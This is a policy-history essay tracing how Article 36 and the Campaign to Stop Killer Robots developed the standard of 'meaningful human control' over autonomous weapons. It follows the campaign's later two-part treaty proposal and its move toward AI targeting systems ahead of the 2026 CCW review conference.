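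Goose came closer to the wording at the conference on 22 April, when he said he wanted a human "meaningfully involved" in decisions to fire. He may have seen Article 36's paper, or campaigners may already have been using the word among themselves. He does not seem to have treated it as a fixed term, because the next day, in a statement from Human Rights Watch (2013), he spoke of keeping a human "in-the-loop".

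None of these earlier texts proposes a legal duty that uses the word "meaningful", applies to individual attacks and includes a list of requirements. Article 36 deserves credit for combining these elements, and very probably for the phrase "meaningful human control". The underlying idea owes a good deal to ICRAC.

### From London to Geneva

Article 36 addressed its November 2013 memorandum to the delegates meeting at the CCW on the 14th and 15th. The memorandum's key question was "what constitutes meaningful human control over individual attacks?" Article 36 asked states to begin with weapons they already had, and to explain how they chose target parameters and limited the area and time in which a weapon operated by itself. It asked how a state that could not explain this for an existing shell could give assurances about a future robot.

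On 15 November the delegates agreed a mandate for talks in 2014. The memorandum probably had little effect on the decision. Before the meeting, UNA-UK, a member of the campaign, reported that France, the chair, was already building support and that campaigners had asked governments on 29 October for a mandate. In a reaction published by Amnesty International UK, Nash said the talks now needed to define "what exactly is meant by 'human control'".

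At the first talks, in May 2014, human control was more popular than a ban. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2014) counted five supporters of a ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that raised human control that year and at least 27 in 2015, and nine that supported a ban by November 2015.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the success of Article 36's phrase, because Human Rights Watch also counted states that spoke of "appropriate" or "effective" control. Its list for 2015 includes Israel, which had argued that requiring meaningful human control was unnecessary because weapons developers already built in human judgement. Israel and the United States preferred "appropriate human judgment". Human Rights Watch thought "control" was more likely to ensure that people could reverse a machine's decision.

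The 2016 memorandum quotes Article 36 on what control means and then cites precedents. A 1907 convention required unanchored sea mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The 1997 landmine treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but allows those that a soldier detonates by remote control. The law of the sea obliges states to control pollution, a positive obligation of the general kind Article 36 had proposed. These examples make a duty of control look less novel, though the pollution rules don't help determine how much a commander must know before an attack.

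### Is "meaningful" too vague?

In *Taming Killer Robots* (2019), Cook, a US Air Force lawyer, calls the standard of meaningful human control "useless, and potentially harmful, without further refinement". Cook quotes the defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, who warned that without a clear definition it could become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase".

Article 36 had answered this criticism in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016). It started from the premises that people broadly reject machines using force without human control, and that pressing a button without understanding the situation is not control in any real sense. It concluded that some substantial degree of control is necessary, and used "meaningful" to stand for the threshold that states still have to define. They would also have to define it if the word were "sufficient" or "appropriate". UNIDIR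 pointed out that humanitarian law already contains undefined terms, such as "unnecessary suffering".

That is a reasonable defence of the adjective, but UNIDIR had found a more serious problem. People were repeating the phrase without "over individual attacks", so some might mean control over a weapon system and others control over its "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets.

Whether the SMArt 155 shell is under human control depends on what must be controlled. An engineer could say that the weapon system is under control because it reliably does what its designers intended. Nobody controls its critical functions after launch, because its sensors select the target. The attack may be under control if the area is small and the commander knows what is in it. Governments could therefore endorse meaningful human control and still disagree about whether anyone may fire the shell.

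Article 36's allies added to the confusion. In 2014 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote about control over "targeting". In 2016 Human Rights Watch defined meaningful human control in terms of the critical functions, but in the same paragraph insisted on control over individual attacks. Heyns stayed closer to the original when he told the Arms Control Association in May 2014 that there was interest in control "over each attack".

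The word "attack" can also be interpreted broadly. Article 36 noted that the 1977 protocol imposes duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including a duty to verify the target. It argued that because these people are human, a machine may not proceed from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

If a commander sends a weapon against a group of armoured vehicles that are close together, this is plausibly one attack. The more widely the vehicles are spread, the less the commander knows about what surrounds each one, and at some point it is no longer reasonable to call it one attack. Article 36 admitted that existing law does not settle where that point lies. It feared that militaries would describe ever larger operations as single attacks, so that they could comply with a duty to control each attack while exercising hardly any control.

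Article 36 and Heather Roff of Arizona State University tried to make the standard more precise. According to Article 36's summary of their 2016 paper, control has to operate before, during and after the use of a weapon, and at the lowest tactical level. *Key elements*, which drew on this work, keeps the three requirements of 2013 and adds that the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that timely intervention must be possible. It argues that, in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer duration means less control, but it sets no maximum for either.

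Cook proposes a similar remedy, which scores a weapon on the time since a human last had control, the area in which it may strike, and how well it discriminates between targets. A poor score on one factor requires better scores on the others. Landmines would usually fail, an air-to-air missile that flies for a few minutes would do well, and an unmanned vessel that hunts submarines for up to 90 days would fall in between. Article 36's 2013 memorandum had already identified time, area and target indicators as the factors that mattered, and its 2017 paper accepted a similar trade-off. Article 36's later papers therefore contained much of the refinement that Cook wanted, though neither Cook nor Article 36 drew an exact line.

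Scharre also objected to a stricter definition that ICRAC proposed in 2014, which would require commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. Cook reports that Scharre pointed out that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult. This objection applies less to Article 36, which said in 2017 that the necessary control was not "absolute".

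UNIDIR raised two cases that are difficult for any version of the standard: an enemy jamming communications, and a battle in which machines act faster than people can follow. Limits on area and time help with jamming because a commander can set them before launch. They help less with speed, since even a short engagement in a small area may involve many decisions that no human has time to consider.

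## Article 36 in the growing coalition, 2014 to 2026

The campaign grew from 48 NGOs in 23 countries in November 2013 to 301 organisations in 76 countries at the end of 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*. About two thirds of the growth came after October 2019, when the campaign told the UN General Assembly that it had more than 130 members (Stop Killer Robots 2019). It had 172 in March 2021, according to Wareham's *Passing the Baton*.

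These totals are a better measure of support than of work. Joining is free, and Stop Killer Robots asks applicants only to endorse its policy, accept its rules of membership and fill in a form. Avaaz, an online network with nearly 69 million members, counts as one member. The campaign also gives its members small grants, which totalled $232,280 between June 2024 and March 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). The grant programme had reached 59 countries since 2018, and it probably helped the coalition spread so widely.

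### Who ran the campaign

Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until March 2021, when Wareham stepped down as coordinator and the campaign's staff took over. Mines Action Canada, another founder, was the campaign's fiscal and legal sponsor until 2025 and managed its money and personnel. The last two annual reports don't give the year this arrangement began, so it may have overlapped with Wareham's time as coordinator. The campaign set up its own association in Switzerland in 2023 but left it dormant throughout 2024. Nicole van Rooijen, who had worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross, became executive director in January 2025, and the association began operating that August.

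Moyes had a leading role in the campaign for part of this period. In August 2021 he wrote an editorial for diplomats on behalf of the campaign rather than Article 36. At the end of that year, Amnesty International UK's press release *Geneva*, on the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, quoted him as "Coordinator at Stop Killer Robots". He probably held the role temporarily, because Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* page mentions only Human Rights Watch as a past coordinator.

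Article 36 has been on the steering committee throughout. The list for 2018 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *Steering Committee members* (2018).

| Organisations | 2013 | 2018 | 2025 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, Human Rights Watch, ICRAC, Mines Action Canada, PAX (formerly IKV Pax Christi) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nobel Women's Initiative, Pugwash, Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, Association for Aid and Relief, Japan | yes | yes | no | no |
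| Amnesty International, SEHLAC (a Latin American network) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Cultural Youth Movement Education Foundation (Nigeria), Protection (Egypt and France) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Norwegian People's Aid, Privacy International, Soka Gakkai International | no | no | no | yes |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 9 | 12 |

Five of the seven founders remain. The 2025 annual report lists nine members. In a recruitment notice, Stop Killer Robots named the same nine organisations and said it wanted to add three. The campaign's website, which is more recent than the report, lists those nine and three new members, twelve in all.

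In August 2025 Elizabeth Minor, an adviser at Article 36 who had helped write its proposals for regulating autonomous weapons, became the campaign's head of policy. The campaign had by then held nearly the same position as Article 36 for more than four years, so her appointment cannot explain why the two policies are so alike.

### From a ban to a ban with rules

In April 2013 the campaign wanted what Human Rights Watch called a "preemptive and comprehensive ban" on fully autonomous weapons, which did not yet exist. Digital Watch's *Stop Killer Robots* lists the campaign's three current demands: states should ban autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, ban all systems that use sensors to target people, and regulate all other autonomous weapons. These demands extend to weapons that armies already own, and would allow armies to keep many of them.

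Article 36 published this structure in August 2019 in *Target profiles*, a discussion paper by Moyes. He sorted weapons by what the commander decides. Someone who fires an ordinary artillery shell chooses a place and a time, while someone who lays a mine or switches on a missile-defence gun chooses a kind of target, and the weapon's sensors determine where and when it strikes.

Such a weapon needs a target profile, the set of conditions under which it will apply force. For a typical anti-personnel mine, the profile is a weight of more than 10 kilograms on the sensor. For an anti-vehicle mine, the weight might be 150 kilograms. The anti-personnel mine is designed for soldiers, but a child also weighs more than 10 kilograms. Moyes thought commanders could judge the risk of an attack only if they knew what else might match the profile where they planned to use the weapon.

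Most of Moyes's proposed rules follow from this. He proposed that states ban weapons that can change their own target profiles during use, and weapons whose profiles nobody can properly understand, because commanders cannot know what those weapons will strike. Users of other weapons would have to understand the system and limit where and for how long it operates. He also proposed a ban on profiles that represent people, but that rule needs a separate justification.

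The structure offered a way to avoid an old argument about definitions. Germany wanted to limit the talks to futuristic systems that reason about a situation without pre-defined goals. Moyes observed that a weapon that sets its own goals would presumably write its own target profiles. He could therefore treat Germany's category as one of the things to prohibit in a much broader treaty.

In October 2020 Minor and Moyes (2020), in *Regulating autonomy in weapons systems*, turned the scheme into a leaflet, which the campaign later put on its own website. The leaflet, *Regulating Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2021) in the campaign's copy, applies the rules to real weapons:

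- The Super aEgis II, a sentry gun, would be illegal in its automatic mode, in which it fires when it senses a person.
- The Brimstone anti-tank missile, which can search an area for objects with a particular signature, would be legal if it was predictable enough and its users controlled the area and duration of the search.
- The Phalanx, the naval gun that the Ministry of Defence had cited in 2013, would also be legal, under rules modelled on what some militaries already do.

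At the 2013 conference, Moyes's workshop had found ship defences acceptable but could not say why. The leaflet's reason is that these guns shoot at missiles and their users can keep them within limits.

The leaflet proposes a ban on "black box" systems, such as those whose target profiles come from machine learning. Nearly all modern software that recognises objects in images is made with machine learning, so read literally, the ban would cover most weapons that identify a tank by its appearance. Article 36 had been more careful the year before in its policy note on the structure, which Moyes (2019) announced on 25 November in *A structure for regulating 'autonomy' in weapons systems*. The note objects to machine learning where it leaves commanders ignorant of the characteristics that will trigger an attack. A manufacturer would reply that commanders learn enough from thorough testing, and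 Article 36 (2019) did not specify how much they must know.

### How the campaign changed its policy

In October 2019 the campaign was still working to "preemptively ban fully autonomous weapons". In November 2019 it published *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch had written with her law students. Docherty proposed a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, with prohibitions and positive obligations to put it into effect. She argued that together these would "effectively" ban fully autonomous weapons, so in her view the campaign was keeping its original aim.

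She wrote tentatively that the prohibitions "could also extend" to weapons that target people. The hesitation was gone by February 2020, when Docherty (2020) answered common questions about the proposal in *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* and listed these weapons among those the treaty would ban. In early 2021, Jones's *Digital Dehumanisation* described the ban on targeting people as one of the campaign's three pillars. That March, Minor and Peter Asaro of ICRAC argued for this ban before more than 180 campaigners, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Demanding the Future We Want* (2021).

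Moyes's August 2021 editorial, *Drawing bold moral lines against autonomy in weapon systems*, gave the campaign's demands as two prohibitions and a set of positive obligations. The list left out Docherty's general duty, so it was closer to Article 36's version than to the campaign's 2019 paper. The campaign's demands therefore changed between November 2019 and mid-2021, and people from Article 36, Human Rights Watch and ICRAC all took part in the change.

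Docherty cited Article 36's *Target profiles* for the treaty's scope, which was to cover all weapons that select and engage targets based on sensor inputs, and for the proposal to ban those that target people. In 2020 she also quoted Article 36's defence of the word "meaningful".

Elsewhere the two proposals are only similar. Docherty and Moyes both wanted to ban weapons that change their own settings without human approval and to set limits on area and duration. But Docherty attributed her account of human control to "international discussions and numerous publications". Article 36 had called for a positive obligation since 2013, so it probably influenced that part too, though this is not stated in the campaign's paper.

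The International Committee of the Red Cross adopted a similar position in May 2021, calling on states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch (2021) noted that this was close to the campaign's proposal but did not suggest that either had copied the other. The Red Cross had some influence on Article 36. In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm supported her case with an earlier Red Cross suggestion that ethical considerations might rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. In a submission to the UN Secretary-General, Article 36 (2024) took credit for "framing" the requirement of meaningful human control, but only for "promoting" the combination of prohibitions and positive obligations.

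### Why ban weapons that target people?

Docherty's proposed ban on targeting people applies even to weapons under meaningful human control, so it needs a justification other than lack of control. Brehm's paper contains the fullest one.

She argues partly that sensors would lead to mistakes, because they poorly capture the circumstances that determine whether someone is taking a direct part in hostilities or trying to surrender. Detecting a gun is not enough, even when combined with data on the person's clothes, gestures and location. This argument resembles Sharkey's from 2012 and has the same weakness.

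Brehm considered two ways a military might try to get around the problem. It could clear an area of civilians and let the weapon attack anyone who remained. She feared that this would reverse the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt, and that people inside the zone might have to show that they were not targets. A military could also wait for better software. Brehm replied that the law requires judgement and cannot be reduced to a calculation, and that a soldier may decide to spare even a person who fits the description of a lawful target.

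That last point is the best answer to Arkin's claim that robots might behave better than soldiers, because it does not depend on error rates. But it will not persuade someone who cares mainly about the number of civilian deaths.

The ban's distinction between people and objects is also difficult to defend on grounds of dignity alone. It would protect a soldier on foot from a sensor that recognises human shapes, but not a tank crew from a sensor that recognises tanks. Brehm acknowledged that weapons aimed at objects kill the people inside them. She thought many of her objections applied to those weapons too, but that their use might be justifiable in limited circumstances, "which are yet to be defined".

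The distinction between targeting people and targeting vehicles is easier to defend on practical grounds. Civilians on foot look much like soldiers on foot, whereas few civilian vehicles look like tanks. States have also set a precedent by treating anti-personnel mines more strictly than other landmines. But Article 36 had been stricter in March 2012, when Nash, Moyes and Bolton placed anti-vehicle mines beyond their "red line". The 2019 structure would regulate those mines rather than ban them.

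### What a plain ban had in its favour

Docherty explained that prohibitions are clear, which makes them easier to monitor and enforce, and that they attach a strong stigma to the weapon because they are absolute. Rules about use have these advantages to a lesser degree. An inspector can examine a missile, but would have trouble establishing what a commander knew about a road at the time of an attack.

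A plain ban is also easier to explain to the public. In her farewell article of March 2021, Wareham still wrote of "an international treaty banning killer robots", and the campaign has always kept the word "Stop" in its name.

Participants in the 2013 workshops had worried that people would think the campaign approved of whatever its ban didn't cover. A treaty with rules for using the Brimstone makes that approval explicit. But a ban confined to fully autonomous weapons would put no new rules on the Brimstone, so campaigners who dislike such weapons gain some restrictions on them by accepting regulation.

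The more serious danger is that governments will adopt only the parts they like. Moyes reported in August 2021 that many states were converging on the two-part structure but disagreed about whether it should be a legal instrument or a set of best practices. A paper published by the German army in October 2019 had suggested that it would be enough to prohibit lethal anti-personnel systems with certain further attributes. Brehm warned that this would leave out weapons aimed mainly at objects, multipurpose weapons, and weapons that use "less-lethal" force against people.

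Even so, the change was probably right. The plain ban required an agreed definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and a government could escape the ban by describing its own weapons as less than fully autonomous. Article 36 had complained of this in Britain's pledge. The new structure starts from a broad category that includes existing weapons, so a government gains less by arguing about labels. It also reduces a source of opposition, since Docherty could assure states that the treaty was unlikely to restrict the Phalanx or Israel's Iron Dome missile defences.

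### AI targeting and the 2026 review conference

In 2025 the campaign widened its remit to include AI-enabled targeting and decision-support systems, software that helps people choose what to attack. Van Rooijen wrote that a treaty on autonomous weapons remained the main goal, but she also wanted the campaign to look at what she called "the pipeline of harm", which begins when someone collects personal data without consent and can end with an algorithm selecting that person as a target. The campaign published an interview that discussed Lavender and Habsora, two decision-support systems that Israel has reportedly used in Gaza.

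Article 36 took up the same subject on 27 March 2026. Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, called on states to stop using AI systems as a basis for target recommendations until there are international rules. Under the rules they proposed, such systems could not be the primary basis for decisions about life and death, and people would have a right to keep their personal data out of these systems. States would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm results.

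Some governments say these systems could protect civilians. Article 36 responded that the pattern so far had been more attacks with "scant human evaluation", and that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh harm in real conflicts. The statement gives no figures for the attacks or the harm, so it will not persuade anyone who disputes the pattern.

The demand goes beyond the structure Article 36 designed in 2019, which covers only weapons that apply force without a person evaluating the sensor data. The structure does not cover a system that recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approves every recommendation within seconds. Article 36's original 2013 standard fits this case better, because an officer who merely approves a list does not know why each target is on it.

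Guyot and Moyes also urged states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons at the CCW's review conference later in the year. The previous review conference, in 2021, had ended without agreement after opposition from Russia and the United States, and campaigners had talked of taking the issue elsewhere. Support had since grown. By November 2025, 46 states had declared the draft text before the CCW a sufficient basis for negotiations, and in December 164 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution anticipating such negotiations.

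Van Rooijen likewise called on states to act at the conference, scheduled for November 2026. But under the CCW's consensus rule, a single government could prevent the conference from opening negotiations.
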